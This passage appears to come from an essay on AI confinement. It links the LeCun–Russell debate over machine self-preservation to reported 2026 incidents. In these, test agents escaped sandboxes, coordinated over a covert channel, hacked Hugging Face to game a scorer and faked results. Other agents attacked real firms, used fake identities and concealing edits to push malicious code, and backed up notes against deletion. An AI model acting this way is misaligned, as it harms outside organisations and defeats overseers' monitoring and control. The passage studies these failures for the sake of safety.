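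Russell, who had warned that an oracle would have a reason to escape, replied that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without having an instinct to do so. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is switched off. LeCun answered that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

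LeCun and Russell disagree more about design than about instinct. LeCun's answer works for a goal with a clear end, such as fetching one cup of coffee, but an AI told to make as much money as possible never finishes. The safeguards would also have to cover situations the designers had not foreseen. During tests in 2026, several AI systems got past barriers or attacked outsiders, and investigators could read the reasoning the models wrote as they did so.

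### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an AI agent must attack a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. But the agents could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another, and some exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet.

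They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. At the attack's height, over 90% of the agents active on the message board took part. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

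The service was the kind of channel Lampson worried about, since nobody had built it to carry messages between agents. It let agents confined in separate boxes work together. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others shared tools and passed on their notes before their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that one agent of similar ability could not have done alone, even with a very long run. Keepers who test one copy of a model may therefore underestimate what many copies can do together.

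### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their answers would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the required answer for any of their tasks. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), had described the agents as looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets.

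OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so they attacked mainly because they were mistaken about the test.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
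| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or login details come closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because they were collecting resources with many possible uses. One agent that became a leader of the attack reasoned that any logs it found might contain something new and that it could help the wider group. Many agents had no clear account of how breaking in would help them.

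The agents showed much less sign of a drive to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their runs, because the results would help others. Other agents pressured the reluctant ones. One agent with much of its computing budget left concluded "Sacrifice rational" after writing that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

This is what LeCun would expect of a machine without a survival instinct. It is also compatible with instrumental convergence, because survival is useful to an agent only while it can still reach its goal. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances. Neither theory explains well why agents helped others when doing so set back their own task. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they had learned to cooperate in other settings too.

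The agents often recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulating a real person. These objections rarely stopped the other agents. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none that told one.

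This evidence about motives is weaker than it may appear from the numbers. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they did not check its classification of motives in detail. They could not question the other model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. A model's written reasoning may also leave out part of what determined its behaviour.

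### Impossible tasks and learned habits

OpenAI's analysis better explains why the agents kept looking for a way out. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could work longer were more likely to join in. Agents mostly went outside the test environment when they could not succeed within it, as the calculation about the boxed AI would suggest.

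Keepers could reduce this motive by giving a confined AI only tasks it can complete in the box. But they often wouldn't know which tasks those were. A question about a new disease might be answerable from the data they had supplied, or it might require an experiment that nobody had done. Keepers would have particular trouble judging whether the AI could answer questions that people could not answer themselves, and a superintelligence would be most valuable for those questions.

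Training had also unintentionally strengthened the habit. OpenAI found cases in which an agent had broken into parts of its training environment to complete a task and received a reward for succeeding. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the internal model. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task.

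That reduction supports LeCun's view that designers can influence such behaviour a great deal. It gives less support to his confidence that they will do so in time, since it was only after the attack that OpenAI discovered much of what its training had rewarded. If the reduction had applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven agents would have been much less capable than 700, but a more capable agent might not need help from others.

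Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their work, which would break another of the guarantees Babcock asked of a container. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. More skilful falsification would be harder to find, and the investigators could not rule out having missed some.

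### Claude and the simulation that was real

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had meant the tests to be isolated and had told the models that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left the models with access, so Claude did not have to overcome a barrier to reach the internet.

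The models were looking for a hidden piece of information, as their instructions required, but they treated real computers as part of the exercise. Their behaviour differed once they saw evidence that it was not an exercise:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and carried on. It obtained login details and several hundred rows of a working database.
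- *Claude Mythos 5* published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. As the developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account. But the facts it gives support the conclusion to some extent, since the models had instructions to attack something and nobody had told them where to stop. Opus 4.7's behaviour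 is the hardest to excuse, because it continued after recognising that the target was real.

These incidents show a danger in Chalmers's plan to study AIs inside a virtual world that they take to be real. An AI that knows its keepers often test it in simulations can make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a simulation where nothing it does can hurt anyone. If the keepers rely on the AI to behave well should confinement fail, misinforming it about its confinement makes that good behaviour less reliable.

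### Tests with the door open

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests in which agents could reach other people's systems without escaping, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access to learn what they could do in realistic conditions. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Seven models attempted a simulated cyberattack in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test.

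Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also warns that so few events under such unusual conditions don't show how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused. This was closer to a real gatekeeper's situation than the AI-box games or the persuasion experiments, since the agent had a practical reason to deceive and the person had the power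 to say no. But the maintainer was defending a project from strangers and had not spent months talking with the AI, as a gatekeeper might.

AISI believes that the agents did all this to complete their task. Errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox into AISI's other systems, but this may only be because they already had internet access and did not need to.

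That summer, a second independent tester disclosed further attempts by OpenAI and Anthropic models to compromise outside systems, some of them successful, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In June, OpenAI agents had also posted messages on a German wiki, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Some posts were about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated, and when the wiki's administrator began deleting pages, one agent made a backup. This looks more like self-preservation than anything in the other cases, although the agents were protecting their notes rather than themselves. In September, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agents had reached more sites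 than previously known.

### How long it took people to notice

The three best-documented cases differ greatly in how quickly the organisation running the test found out:

| Test | Activity began | The organisation running it found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents reached the internet | 20 July | 12 days |
| Anthropic: misconfigured tests | April, for the earliest case | 23–24 July | About three months |
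| AISI: tests with internet access | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. General monitoring caught the activity, but AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. Anthropic found its cases only because it reviewed old records after hearing about OpenAI's. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

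In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible but not which model they were using. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and realised that the two events were connected.

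OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. On 8 May, an agent working on an impossible task in a training run tried and failed to get around its internet restrictions. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this around then. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the package service. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained control of it, closed the flaw they had used, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents found a new way to exchange messages.

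Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding did not understand in early July that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Bostrom had worried that impatient developers might ignore their tripwires. Some of OpenAI's tripwires worked, but people treated each alert as a fault to repair rather than as evidence of what the models would do next.

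The restart also shows how hard it is to return a machine to a clean state. OpenAI had replaced the package service with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' old messages. But it had trained its internal model while agents were using the service to communicate and reach the internet, and it believes this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of the service. Two of Babcock's guarantees, a secure reset and tests that cannot affect one another, had failed.

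### Copying itself somewhere else

Developers could still switch these agents off because the models ran on the developers' computers. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the internal model's family except for one little-used version, which it found and stopped six days later. An AI that had copied itself to computers elsewhere would be much harder to stop. Anthropic says none of its models did so in the incidents it found.

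AISI has separately tested the skills a model would need to replicate in this way, such as obtaining money and computing power. In two years, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%. The tests use simplified, controlled conditions, and AISI cautions that they do not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete every stage while people tried to stop it. If there were four independent stages and it had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. But a model that can try repeatedly does not need a high chance of success on each attempt, and the success rate in AISI's tests has risen very fast.

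### What kind of box failed

The events of 2026 may preview what a superintelligence would do to any box. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available in a version with more safeguards. If agents of that ability can find unknown flaws and cooperate through a service not meant for conversation, a far more intelligent machine should find more. Vinge thought his prisoner would need years of its own time to get out, but these agents went from their first messages to control of another company's servers in about three days.

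But none of these sandboxes was designed to hold an AI that was determined to get out. OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility", because many of the agents needed software packages or web pages for their work. Anthropic accidentally left a connection open, and AISI did so deliberately. All three had also switched off protections that they or the developers use in public products. In Babcock and colleagues' terms, this was light or perhaps medium containment. None of the tests used a sealed room with a single text channel and a keeper who read every message, so the failures are poor evidence about how well such a box would hold.

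They are much better evidence about the boxes developers are likely to use. A strict box is practical for one machine that answers a few important questions. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, for days at a time, and no group of keepers could have read all their output. A developer that needs work on this scale will probably want shared services and automated monitoring, even if a more careful design would avoid them.

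The attack on Hugging Face only partly supports another argument that defenders of confinement can make, that people found these failures and stopped them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, and Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the following day. In the AISI case, the institute credits human vigilance more than any technical barrier with preventing the worst outcomes. The known cases are also a biased sample, because failures that nobody notices go unrecorded.

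The defenders can reply better by pointing to what developers did next. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI promised several independent barriers around high-risk work, so that an agent that got through one would still face the others. It also said that such work would no longer have any direct or indirect route to the internet, though some of it could still use a stored copy of web material. AISI decided that staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These changes make testing slower and less realistic, but they are the kind of repair that a soft takeoff would give people time to make.

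Some repairs were still in progress when OpenAI published its report. The company was developing tools to test its research environments regularly using its own models, and working towards AI agents that would continuously search those environments for weaknesses. Such tests can still miss a flaw that only a more capable agent would find.
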